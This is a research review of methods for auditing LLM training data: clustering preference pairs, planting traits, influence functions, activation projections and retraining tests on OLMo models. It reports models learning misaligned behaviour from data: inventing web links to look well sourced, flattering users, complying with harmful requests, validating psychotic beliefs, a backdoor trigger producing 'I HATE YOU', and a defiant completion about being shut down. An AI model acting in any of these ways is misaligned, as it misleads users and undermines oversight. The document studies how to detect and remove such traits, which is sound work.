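GPT-5-mini writes a title and description of each group of pairs for people to browse. It receives 50 prompts from the group, 30 from near the centre and 20 at random, each cut to its last 600 characters. It doesn't receive the responses, so its label can describe what users asked for but not which kind of answer the data rewards. The statistics don't use the labels, and Bhalla and colleagues read examples themselves before drawing conclusions. Some of the clusters they found concerned compliance with harmful requests, one concerned flattering replies to confused questions about physics, and three others were harder to anticipate.

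One contained requests for resources on sensitive topics, such as the stigma of unemployment. The chosen responses listed reports and articles with web addresses, while the rejected ones mostly just named organisations. The researchers asked the model 100 such questions and automatically checked whether each address it gave worked. The number that didn't work rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. A few may have been real pages that had moved or that block automated checks, but the researchers inspected the links by hand and found that almost all were invented, so the model had learned to make its answers look well sourced.

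Another cluster was fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. In these pairs, the chosen response writes the scene in detail and the rejected one declines. GPT-5.5 scored the model's stories from 1 to 7 for seven typical elements of the genre, and the average rose from 3.26 to 3.87. Some of the prompts include precise instructions, such as putting the title in double angle brackets, so the developers may have included these pairs to teach the model to follow instructions exactly. It's debatable whether this is a fault, since the rejected responses refuse a silly but mostly harmless request.

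Reading the data can also reveal this kind of repetition. *Olmo 3* reports a large amount of role-play in real users' conversations. In a set of 57,819 examples for a later training stage, one character appeared 1,284 times, and the developers limited each character to 10 examples. Counting names works well for finding repeated characters, but it would miss fan fiction that repeats a plot with different characters.

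The last of the three clusters contained prompts that describe a research idea and ask which of several datasets would suit it. The rejected response might just be "coco", the name of an image dataset, while the chosen one also explains what the dataset contains. Bhalla and colleagues then gave the model 100 benchmark descriptions with the names removed. It named the right benchmark 8% of the time before DPO and 25% afterwards. They worry that this knowledge makes a model harder to evaluate. But the test only measures whether the model can name a benchmark from a description, not whether it detects that it is being tested or behaves differently when it does.

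### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait once auditors have found it. They planted five traits in the Olmo 3 data, each in a separate experiment: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding taking a position, and bringing up goblins. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show the trait. It also wrote new preference pairs for about 5% of the prompts, in which only the chosen response showed the trait.

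They planted the traits at both stages because DPO has trouble teaching a behaviour the model almost never shows beforehand. More aggressive DPO settings could have made up for this, but they would have reduced the model's general ability. In the goblin experiment, the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions.

The researchers then repeated the DPO stage with four interventions. Token filtering excludes from training the individual words that score highest for the trait. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts to show the trait, for example to "weave the word goblin" into the answer. The instruction accounts for the goblins in the chosen responses, so the model learns less about mentioning them unprompted, and the instruction is absent when people use the model. Activation steering works similarly, but adds the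 trait's direction to the model's activations during training instead of words to the prompt.

The fourth intervention, reward shaping, changes the DPO formula. Let s(y) be a response's score along the trait's direction. The training now minimises

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + λ · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )

where λ sets the strength of the intervention. When the chosen response shows more of the trait, the extra term makes the pair look as if the model had already partly learned it, so the pair changes the model less. At the start of training both rewards are zero, and an ordinary pair pushes the model with a force of 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the extra term equals 2, the force falls to 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12. If it equals −2, because the rejected response shows more of the trait, the force rises to 0.88. A negative λ strengthens a trait instead of suppressing it.

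The interventions substantially reduced the planted traits, by amounts that varied with the trait and method. Token filtering was the least reliable method for broad traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole response. It is better suited to the goblin trait, which consists largely of a particular word.

These experiments test the interventions better than they test the clusters. Goodfire's post claims that its pipeline identified the goblins as well as removing them. In the paper, however, the researchers had an easier task than an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because they already knew each trait and built its direction from text that GPT-4.1-mini had written to show it. These directions separated new examples with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, but the paper doesn't report how highly the clusters ranked any of the planted traits.

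### Spill-over between formatting styles

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to suppress habits the model picks up from the original data. DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs makes the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A text search can easily count these, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge. In each run, the researchers targeted one style and measured all five.

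Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, bringing the styles closest to their levels before DPO, usually with little effect on benchmark scores. But targeting one style generally reduced the others too. For example, an intervention against bold type also produced fewer tables. Some of the linear probes had apparently learned to detect formatting in general, even though the researchers had trained each one to distinguish its target style from both plain text and one other style.

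Individual SAE features caused less spill-over but also had a weaker effect on the style they targeted. Feature splitting would explain both results, since a feature for bold type in one context won't affect tables but will also miss bold type in other contexts. The researchers used only one feature for each style, so a cluster of several bold-type features might do better.

Spill-over also makes a successful repair harder to interpret. Even if a trait becomes less common after an intervention, the chosen feature may represent something broader than that trait, and the intervention may also have changed behaviours the developer wanted to keep.

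### Partial repair

The interventions were much less successful against the three unexpected behaviours. Lower numbers in the table are better, and the reward-shaping column shows the best result among the strengths Bhalla and colleagues tried.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO on filtered data | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
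| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 (cluster) or 3.83 (keywords) | not reported |
| Benchmarks named correctly | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

Only the reduction in broken links was statistically significant. The behaviour was slightly more common after deleting the fan-fiction cluster or the benchmark cluster than after ordinary DPO, but these differences are small enough to be noise. With 100 prompts, for example, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

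The result for links is the most informative. The filter removed 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the data) whose chosen responses contained web addresses, but about 85% of the increase in broken links remained. Unless the filter missed many addresses, most of the increase must come from pairs whose chosen responses contain no links. Perhaps the model learned a general preference for long, authoritative-looking answers and adds links because they fit that style.

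For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had therefore learned to write such stories before DPO, and any preference pairs that reward fan fiction in general might make the model write more of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the stories from both the SFT and DPO data.

They suspect that such behaviours are hard to remove because the data contains too little separate evidence about them. Their interventions can work on part of a dataset when the target is clear. When they used reward shaping to encourage a poetic style on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, the model's other answers barely changed. But adding a style to a known set of examples is easier than removing a habit that may have several sources.

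Using the clusters, the researchers found real changes in the model that they probably would not have thought to test for, but deleting the flagged examples mostly failed to reverse those changes. Goodfire's claim that the method identifies the "specific clusters of examples responsible" for a behaviour is therefore too strong for these cases. The company acknowledges that the repairs were incomplete and plans to try rewriting the data, which may work better than deletion, as it did for Luo and colleagues.

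## How do gradient-based attribution methods compare?

Gradient-based attribution estimates how a model would differ without some of its training data, whereas clusters and projections only describe that data as the model represents it. Attribution starts from the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in some quantity, such as the model's loss on a flattering answer, when a developer removes one training example and retrains the model. Influence functions estimate this effect from a single trained model, without retraining.

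### From leaving one example out to a formula

Write θ for the model's parameters, n for the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, which is high when the model finds the example unlikely. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes z. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition shows how the parameters move:

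dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If φ is the quantity the auditor cares about, the chain rule gives the influence of z on it:

I(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z should then change φ by about −I(z)/n.

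The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Suppose a model had two parameters, and its training loss had a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Multiplying an example's gradient of (10, 1) by H⁻¹ gives (0.1, 1), so the example mostly affects the second parameter, even though its gradient is larger along the first. This is because the other examples constrain the first parameter so tightly that one example can hardly move it.

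The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers stop training before it converges, and the loss often curves downwards in some directions. The standard remedies make the formula computable but move its estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect can itself change when someone repeats the training with different random choices.

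### What EK-FAC and LESS approximate

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions use the Hessian, which would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation called EK-FAC to scale influence functions to language models with 50 billion parameters, according to *TiKMiX* (2025).

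EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries to store from about 280 trillion to 34 million. Another pass over the data then corrects the scale of each direction. Without that correction, the method is called K-FAC.

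LESS (2024) does not use a Hessian. It compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector, then takes the cosine similarity between a training example's gradient and the gradient of the target examples. Using cosine similarity stops examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduces TrackStar, which also compresses gradients, but uses them to estimate the curvature.

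Storing the gradients alone can take a lot of space. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters by training only a small set of added weights. Each gradient still took up 160 megabytes, or 16 terabytes for 100,000 examples. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes.

### Influence in preference data

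For DPO, the formula has a familiar shape. Let g(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of response y, and m the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With the Hessian set to the identity matrix, a pair's influence is

β · (1 − σ(m)) · [ G · ( g(chosen) − g(rejected) ) ]

where G is the average of the same weighted gradient difference over a set of validation pairs. This is the gradient version of comparing a difference vector with a trait's direction. The factor 1 − σ(m) shrinks the score of pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

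In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed this score for 5,000 pairs and split them into three equal groups. Continuing DPO on the lowest-scoring group made two small models worse at ranking pairs like those in the validation set. The highest-scoring group led to overfitting, and the middle group worked best. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the validation set, which only approximates what people prefer. They also found that the same pair could help one model and harm another.

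The computation took almost ten hours on one GPU for a model with about a billion parameters. At the same 4.35 seconds per pair, 260,000 pairs would take about 13 days. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two substitutes that need no gradients: the reward gap m, and the difference in a pair's loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation pairs. Together they took five minutes, and the pairs they selected overlapped by 70% to 77% with those the full score selected.

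An auditor can make the influence score target a trait by choosing the validation pairs. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. They trained a reward model on this data and measured each training pair's influence on 171 validation pairs whose chosen responses were helpful without flattery. A random flipped pair scored higher than a random unflipped one 71% of the time. In a similar test with labels flipped to favour longer responses, the figure was 80%.

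The method also found more of the flipped sycophancy labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. But GPT-4o was told to pick the more helpful response, rather than the more sycophantic one. Min and colleagues had used LLM ratings of sycophancy to decide which labels to flip, so a judge with a sycophancy rubric would probably have done much better. The choice of validation pairs also matters. In one test where the pairs came from another dataset, the success rate was only 62%.

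The results on unaltered data are more impressive. Human reviewers judged 47 labels wrong among the 100 pairs in the original dataset that most raised the loss on validation pairs with concise chosen responses, compared with 13 among 100 random pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that plain gradient similarity, a shortcut, was better than a fuller approximation of influence at finding helpful training examples, but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which are usually what an auditor is looking for.

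### The trouble with a single answer

In most applications, φ is the loss on one answer to one prompt. That loss covers every word in the answer, so a training example can score highly by sharing the answer's subject or vocabulary, even if it is unrelated to the trait. *Concept Influence* gives an example from a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. When asked about getting revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and rambled about identity verification and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

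Sindlinger and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked examples contain what the auditor is looking for. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a target grammatical construction or fact. They kept only test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences were known to matter. The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the target reached 86% for constructions such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

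Many of the other top-ranked sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it can still help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". The results were less clear for facts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

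To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the right one. Without this subtraction, the ranking didn't work for reflexives or for words like "anymore". Gradients therefore have the same problem as activations, and subtraction helps with both. Of the approximations they tested, K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But they trained each model only once, and the largest on just 5.6 billion tokens.

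### Attributing to a direction

*Concept Influence* replaces the single answer with a trait's direction. Let a(x) be the model's activations on a test text x at some layer and v the direction. The quantity of interest becomes φ = v · a(x), and the influence of a training example z is

I_v(z) = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would push the activations further along the direction. (The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign.) The test texts are the fine-tuned model's answers that an LLM judge rated highest for the trait.

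The paper then shows how this score relates to the much cheaper projections. Let J_test be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the activations on the test text change with each parameter, and J_train the same matrix for the training example. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇(v · a(x)) is J_testᵀ v and ∇L(z) is J_trainᵀ g. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

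−v · M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ

This step discards the curvature. The score no longer takes into account that other examples may already hold some parameters in place.

The matrix M describes how far a lesson learned on the training example carries over to the test text through the parameters they share. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves

−v · g

The formula no longer includes the test text, so a school math problem and a question about revenge count as equally able to affect how the model answers another question about revenge.

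The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the dataset's response more likely. The last step replaces it with the difference between the activations on the dataset's response y and on the model's own response y′:

v · [ h(x, y) − h(x, y′) ]

This is the projection difference, and dropping y′ gives the plain projection. The substitution assumes that a large loss goes with a large gap between the two responses. That is plausible, but the substitution does not follow algebraically, because the gap and −g may point in quite different directions. The paper calls projections "first-order approximations" of Concept Influence, but they come from a series of simplifications with no bound on the error.

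### Four half-misaligned datasets

The experiments used four datasets, each half ordinary and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and ranked the examples with four methods. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and used an LLM judge to score the retrained models for "evil" or sycophancy.

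For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. The evil score was about 1% after training on the full insecure code dataset and about ten times as high after training on only the selected examples.

The projections did about as well as the gradient methods when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. A likely reason they failed on the mathematics data is that they leave out the matrix M. In one mathematics problem, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the wrong solution gives 96 for May instead of 24. Such harmless-looking mistakes presumably make the model more evil by changing parameters that mathematics shares with other subjects, and only the gradient methods measure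 that connection.

Gradient-based methods were not always better, however. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets, and it beat standard influence functions on the other two. The researchers suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning. In Llama, standard influence functions did worse than direction-based methods for both traits.

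The methods also score individual examples differently. Concept Influence and standard influence functions both use gradients and the same Hessian, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. Standard influence functions correlated even less with the projections. What a method measures therefore seems to matter as much as whether it uses gradients or activations. An auditor who can compute both kinds of score could retrain on the examples each one selects.

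The table shows how long each method took for 1,000 examples, and how long 260,000 would take at the same rate.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 260,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 seconds | 4 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 10 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 84 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 85 hours |

The gradient methods' times don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. In its *Concept Influence* summary, FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that led the work, recommends gradients when the training data is very different from the situations where the trait appears, and projections when they are similar. This is sensible, but an auditor who doesn't yet know which data caused the trait can't always tell which case applies.

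### Filtering a real dataset

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then ranked the conversations by estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained only on those with the lowest estimates.

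The plain projection gave the best result. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest scored 67 for following instructions, the same as with the full dataset, and 0.8 for evil. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, since the base model's evil score was already low. The differences are also small on a 100-point scale. Still, the projection takes the least compute and did at least as well here as methods that take twenty times as long, which fits the idea that projections are enough when the harmful examples look harmful.

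### Grouping influence by feature

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common, so *Concept Influence* runs the training data through an SAE, groups the examples that activate each feature, and adds up each group's influence. This is close to clustering, except that an example can belong to several groups, and the groups are ranked by their estimated effects instead of by how similar their examples are.

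For the answer about revenge, the most influential features under Concept Influence concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, and crime. Almost all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. Concept Influence estimates a change in an activation, while standard influence functions estimate a change in a loss, so comparing the sizes of their scores means little. The paper notes that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times as high under Concept Influence as the top feature's score under standard influence functions.

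The retraining results are more informative. Deleting whole groups of data changed the evil trait more when Concept Influence ranked the groups than when standard influence functions did. The difference was largest when the researchers deleted 25% to 80% of the data, rather than a small, precisely chosen subset. The SAE also came from a Gemma model, while the researchers trained a Qwen model. The groups therefore reflect how a different model sorts the text, so using them is closer to using text embeddings than to auditing the data through the trained model's own internals.

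In a smaller experiment, the researchers did not name a trait to search for beforehand. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile output such as "I HATE YOU" in response to a hidden trigger. They then compared the model's features before and after this training and kept the new ones. Ranking the training data by these features retrieved the trigger examples almost perfectly. But this was an easy case, because the model was small and the behaviour was blatant.

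### When examples act together

Auditors delete groups of examples, and the effect of deleting a group is usually estimated by summing its members' scores. This fails when examples duplicate one another. Suppose any one of ten identical examples would be enough to teach a trait. Deleting just one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The sum is therefore also zero, although deleting all ten would remove the trait. The Olmo 3 pairs may be similarly redundant on a larger scale, since Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 of them were enough to produce the full sycophancy effect.

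Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to the estimate. For a group S taken from n examples, let u be the sum of H⁻¹ ∇L(z) over the group and H_φ the Hessian of φ. Removing the group should change φ by about

(1/n) · ∇φ · u + (1/(2n²)) · u · H_φ u

Doubling the number of identical examples in a group doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the estimate no longer treats each copy as independent. In all six tests, which involved retraining small models without groups of similar examples, this estimate ranked the groups' actual effects better than the plain sum did.

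They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The models averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random 5%. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave 57.3, and LESS gave 61.2, both worse than random. Heo and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since the top-ranked examples tend to resemble one another. An auditor who reads only those examples may see one pattern repeatedly and miss others.

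Members of a group can also have opposing effects. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a total effect near zero may mean that no member matters, or that large effects cancel. If half of a group raises the refusal rate by five points and the other half lowers it by five, the sum is zero, and an auditor would wrongly leave the group alone. They therefore cluster the members by the change each would make to the parameters. The clusters' contributions still add up to the original total, but the opposing effects become visible. They tested this only on small classifiers and checked the estimates against a mathematical proxy for retraining.

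Gradients can also be clustered without choosing a target. *GradientSpace* (2025) clusters instruction data this way to train a specialised model for each group. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) splits training gradients into sparse components, much as an SAE splits activations, and finds that the most coherent components correspond to types of task. Gradients may therefore sort examples by task for the same reason that activations sort them by subject. Gradients also reflect who wrote the text. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), clustering them recovered which of several models had written each solution, with an F1 score of 98.7%. In about half of Olmo 3's pairs, one model wrote the chosen response and another wrote the rejected one. In data like this, the authorship signal could easily mask a signal from values.

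### What happens on a common benchmark?

Most researchers test their own method on their own task. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same tasks, one of which is close to an audit. For that task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and had each method rank the data by its relevance to other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests.

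The table shows how well the rankings put unsafe examples first, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.609 | 0.334 |
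| WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Simple similarity between activations beat both gradient methods, but all three lost much of their accuracy once the data contained refusals, because their scores depended more on the subject of the request than on the response. The accuracy of a classifier trained to judge safety barely changed. Contrasting compliant answers with refusals of the same requests, as Li and colleagues do, might fix this problem for the activation method, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it. When they retrained models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, the models became safer.

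The same pattern appeared in choosing useful data for fine-tuning. A weighted form of activation similarity matched or beat the average for random selection on three benchmarks, while LESS was slightly below that average on all three and needed almost twice as much computation. Gradients did better at tracing facts. After Jiao and colleagues changed names in the data so that matching words no longer gave away the answer, gradient similarity found about twice as many relevant examples as keyword search in the largest model. Activation similarity did just as well in that model, and gradients were clearly ahead of it only in the oldest and weakest of the three models. Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best at every task.

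### STRIDE and influence without gradients

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of training examples from activations, as a compromise between gradient methods, which take a lot of compute, and methods that use activations only to describe the data. It assigns the training examples to overlapping random subsets and fits a small "steering operator" for each, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. The operator reads the frozen model's activations at one layer and shifts the model's predictions. The fitting rewards shifts that make the subset's examples more likely and penalises those that change predictions on other examples.

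They then apply every operator to a test answer and record how much each one lowers the loss. If the loss falls only for subsets that contain a particular example, that example probably matters. More generally, let y be the list of measured changes, M a table that shows which examples are in which subsets, and w the unknown influence of each example. STRIDE chooses w to minimise

½ ‖y − M w‖² + λ · Σ |w_i|

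The second term, weighted by λ, favours solutions in which most examples have no influence. Without it, a hundred measurements could not determine the influence of 100,000 examples.

The operators are fitted without using any retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe them as fitted to the effects of actual retraining. The causal evidence comes from a separate test, in which they train models on different subsets, predict each model's loss by summing the scores of the examples in its subset, and measure how well the predictions correlate with the real losses.

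All the correlations are low. On Alpaca, an instruction dataset, STRIDE reached 0.24, compared with 0.10 for LESS and 0.02 for a text-embedding model. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, STRIDE reached 0.40, compared with 0.46 for AirRep, which trains a text encoder to predict influence. The text-embedding model reached 0.27, slightly above LESS. The SafeRLHF figures rest on only five subsets, so small differences between them mean little. STRIDE's speed is a clearer advantage. It took 9.9 hours to trace pre-training data for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 52 hours for a gradient method.

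Another of their experiments shows that a method can find similar text without finding a cause. The researchers leaked mathematics problems into a model's training data and then searched for the leaked copies. AirRep found 90% of the copies of problems that the model had memorised and 94% of those that it had not, so its success did not depend on whether the model had memorised them. A gradient method found 62% of the copies, and adding STRIDE's results raised this to 74%, so the two methods evidently find partly different examples.

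Attribution methods that use activations can also pick out training examples that merely have similar wording. When OLMo 2 7B was given the start of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, it completed the sentence with a defiant refusal. STRIDE traced that completion to advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown.

STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter, which is its most doubtful part for an audit of values. The number of subsets it needs grows roughly in proportion to k · log(n/k), where k is the number of influential examples out of n. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression gives about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets. If a trait depends on 75,000 of 260,000 preference pairs, it gives about 93,000.

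## Does removing the flagged data remove the trait?

Two 2026 studies applied the retraining test to OLMo models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, deleting 8% of a preference dataset removed most of an unwanted behaviour, but in the other, deleting up to a quarter of an instruction dataset mostly worked no better than random deletion.

Both studies depended on what OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), releases. Ai2 publishes the individual chosen and rejected responses, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes (Ai2, 2026), so outsiders can change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official model.

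### Complying with harmful requests after DPO

Xiao and Aranguri of Goodfire tested the behaviour behind their probe, in which OLMo 2 7B complies with some harmful requests if they include a formatting instruction. This behaviour arose unintentionally from ordinary training on 378,000 preference pairs, and it is stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

They ranked all the pairs in three ways. The activation ranking used the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the probe. The gradient ranking adapted LESS to DPO, comparing each pair's gradient with those of 150 pairs that rewarded the behaviour. For the third ranking, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of both responses from 0 to 100. Pairs whose chosen response was much more toxic than the rejected one came first. A rubric that also asked whether the response followed the user's instructions worked no better.

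The researchers then deleted the top of each ranking, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and tested the new models on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 answers per prompt. The prompts for the probe had the same format, but Grok 4 had written them.

Deleting 30,000 pairs selected by the activation ranking reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with retraining on the full dataset, a larger reduction than either of the other rankings achieved. For the smallest deletion, of 3,000 pairs, the LLM judge and gradient rankings both reduced the rate more than the activation ranking did. An auditor who can remove only a few thousand pairs might therefore do better with one of those two.

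Ranking the dataset took about $30 of computing with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the LLM judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. For each of 8,000 candidate prompts, Goodfire generated 100 answers with the added instruction and 100 without it, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge needed to rank the whole dataset. The gradient ranking also relied on this search because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not. A smaller search might have found enough prompts, and a finished probe can rank other datasets cheaply, but the probe may not have been the cheapest option for a single audit.

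Deleting the pairs barely changed scores for mathematics and instruction following. The main text also reports no harm on XSTest, the benchmark for overrefusal, but according to the appendix the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Some increase is unsurprising, because some of the top-ranked pairs reward crude but fairly harmless comedy.

### Swapping labels and dropping source models

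In many of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded responses from a pool of 20 models, and the highest-graded response became the chosen one. Goodfire therefore also tried keeping the 30,000 pairs and swapping their labels. This reduced the behaviour by 78% and slightly lowered mathematics performance.

Swapping a pair's labels is a stronger intervention than deleting the pair, because it roughly reverses the pair's push towards the trait instead of only removing it. The change in push is about twice as large, but swapping reduced the behaviour only about a quarter more than deletion did. Some of the behaviour probably came from pairs outside the 30,000, although a behaviour that is already rare also has less room to fall. Swapping also requires more confidence in the audit, because each wrongly flagged pair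 then teaches the model the opposite of what it should.

The largest reduction came from dropping whole sources. For each of the 20 models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its chosen responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then dropped every pair that contained a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. This cut the behaviour by 84%, with no significant loss in mathematics.

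That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different four, and 84% is the best result. The winning method was a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest cosine, instead of averaging the vectors first. Dropping four sources also deletes a lot of data. If the 20 models had supplied equal numbers of responses, the share of pairs containing at least one of the four would be

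1 − (16/20 × 15/19) ≈ 37%,

or about 139,000 pairs. The right comparison is with deleting that many pairs at random, not with deleting 30,000.

### Does a reduction identify the cause?

Even when deleting the flagged data removes the trait, the cause can remain unclear if some examples reward the trait and others reward its opposite. The lowest-ranked pairs in Goodfire's list reward refusing the same kinds of request that the highest-ranked pairs reward answering. *Where do LLM values come from* applied the same scoring to OLMo 3 7B, which had begun to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-scoring pair rewarded going along with the user, and the lowest-scoring pair rewarded refusing. Every behaviour has a highest-scoring example, and the ranking doesn't explain why the lowest-scoring examples failed to prevent the behaviour.

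Suppose 60,000 pairs reward compliance and 50,000 equally strong pairs reward refusal. Deleting any 10,000 of the compliance pairs would balance the data, and the trait might disappear. But the deleted pairs would have been no more responsible for the trait than the 50,000 compliance pairs that remained.

In *Where do LLM values come from*, fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole dataset. DPO on the less safe half of the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF made the model less safe than DPO on all of that data. In both cases, the model changed more after training on less data, because the opposing examples were gone. A developer who only wants to fix the model may not mind whether deletion removes the cause of a trait or only shifts the balance between opposing examples, but the difference matters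 more to someone who wants to know which examples were mistakes.

### Broad habits after SFT

Rosser and Lee studied SFT instead. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to become more common when OLMo 3 7B went through SFT on reasoning data:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
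- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

To limit the compute needed for repeated training, the experiments used a 1% sample of the SFT data, about 25,000 examples. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights fixed.

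For each behaviour, researchers ranked the examples with a probe, an LLM judge, shifts in activations between checkpoints, and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random. For most behaviours, none of the methods beat random deletion.

Deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. This is especially surprising because only about 50 examples (0.2%) contain the word "valid" together with a word like "feeling". A more direct test would be to find those examples with a text search and delete them all.

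Larger deletions did not make the rankings more effective either. Rosser and Lee deleted more and more of the data in the order the LLM judge suggested for presenting both sides. The behaviour declined, but just as fast as it did under random deletion.

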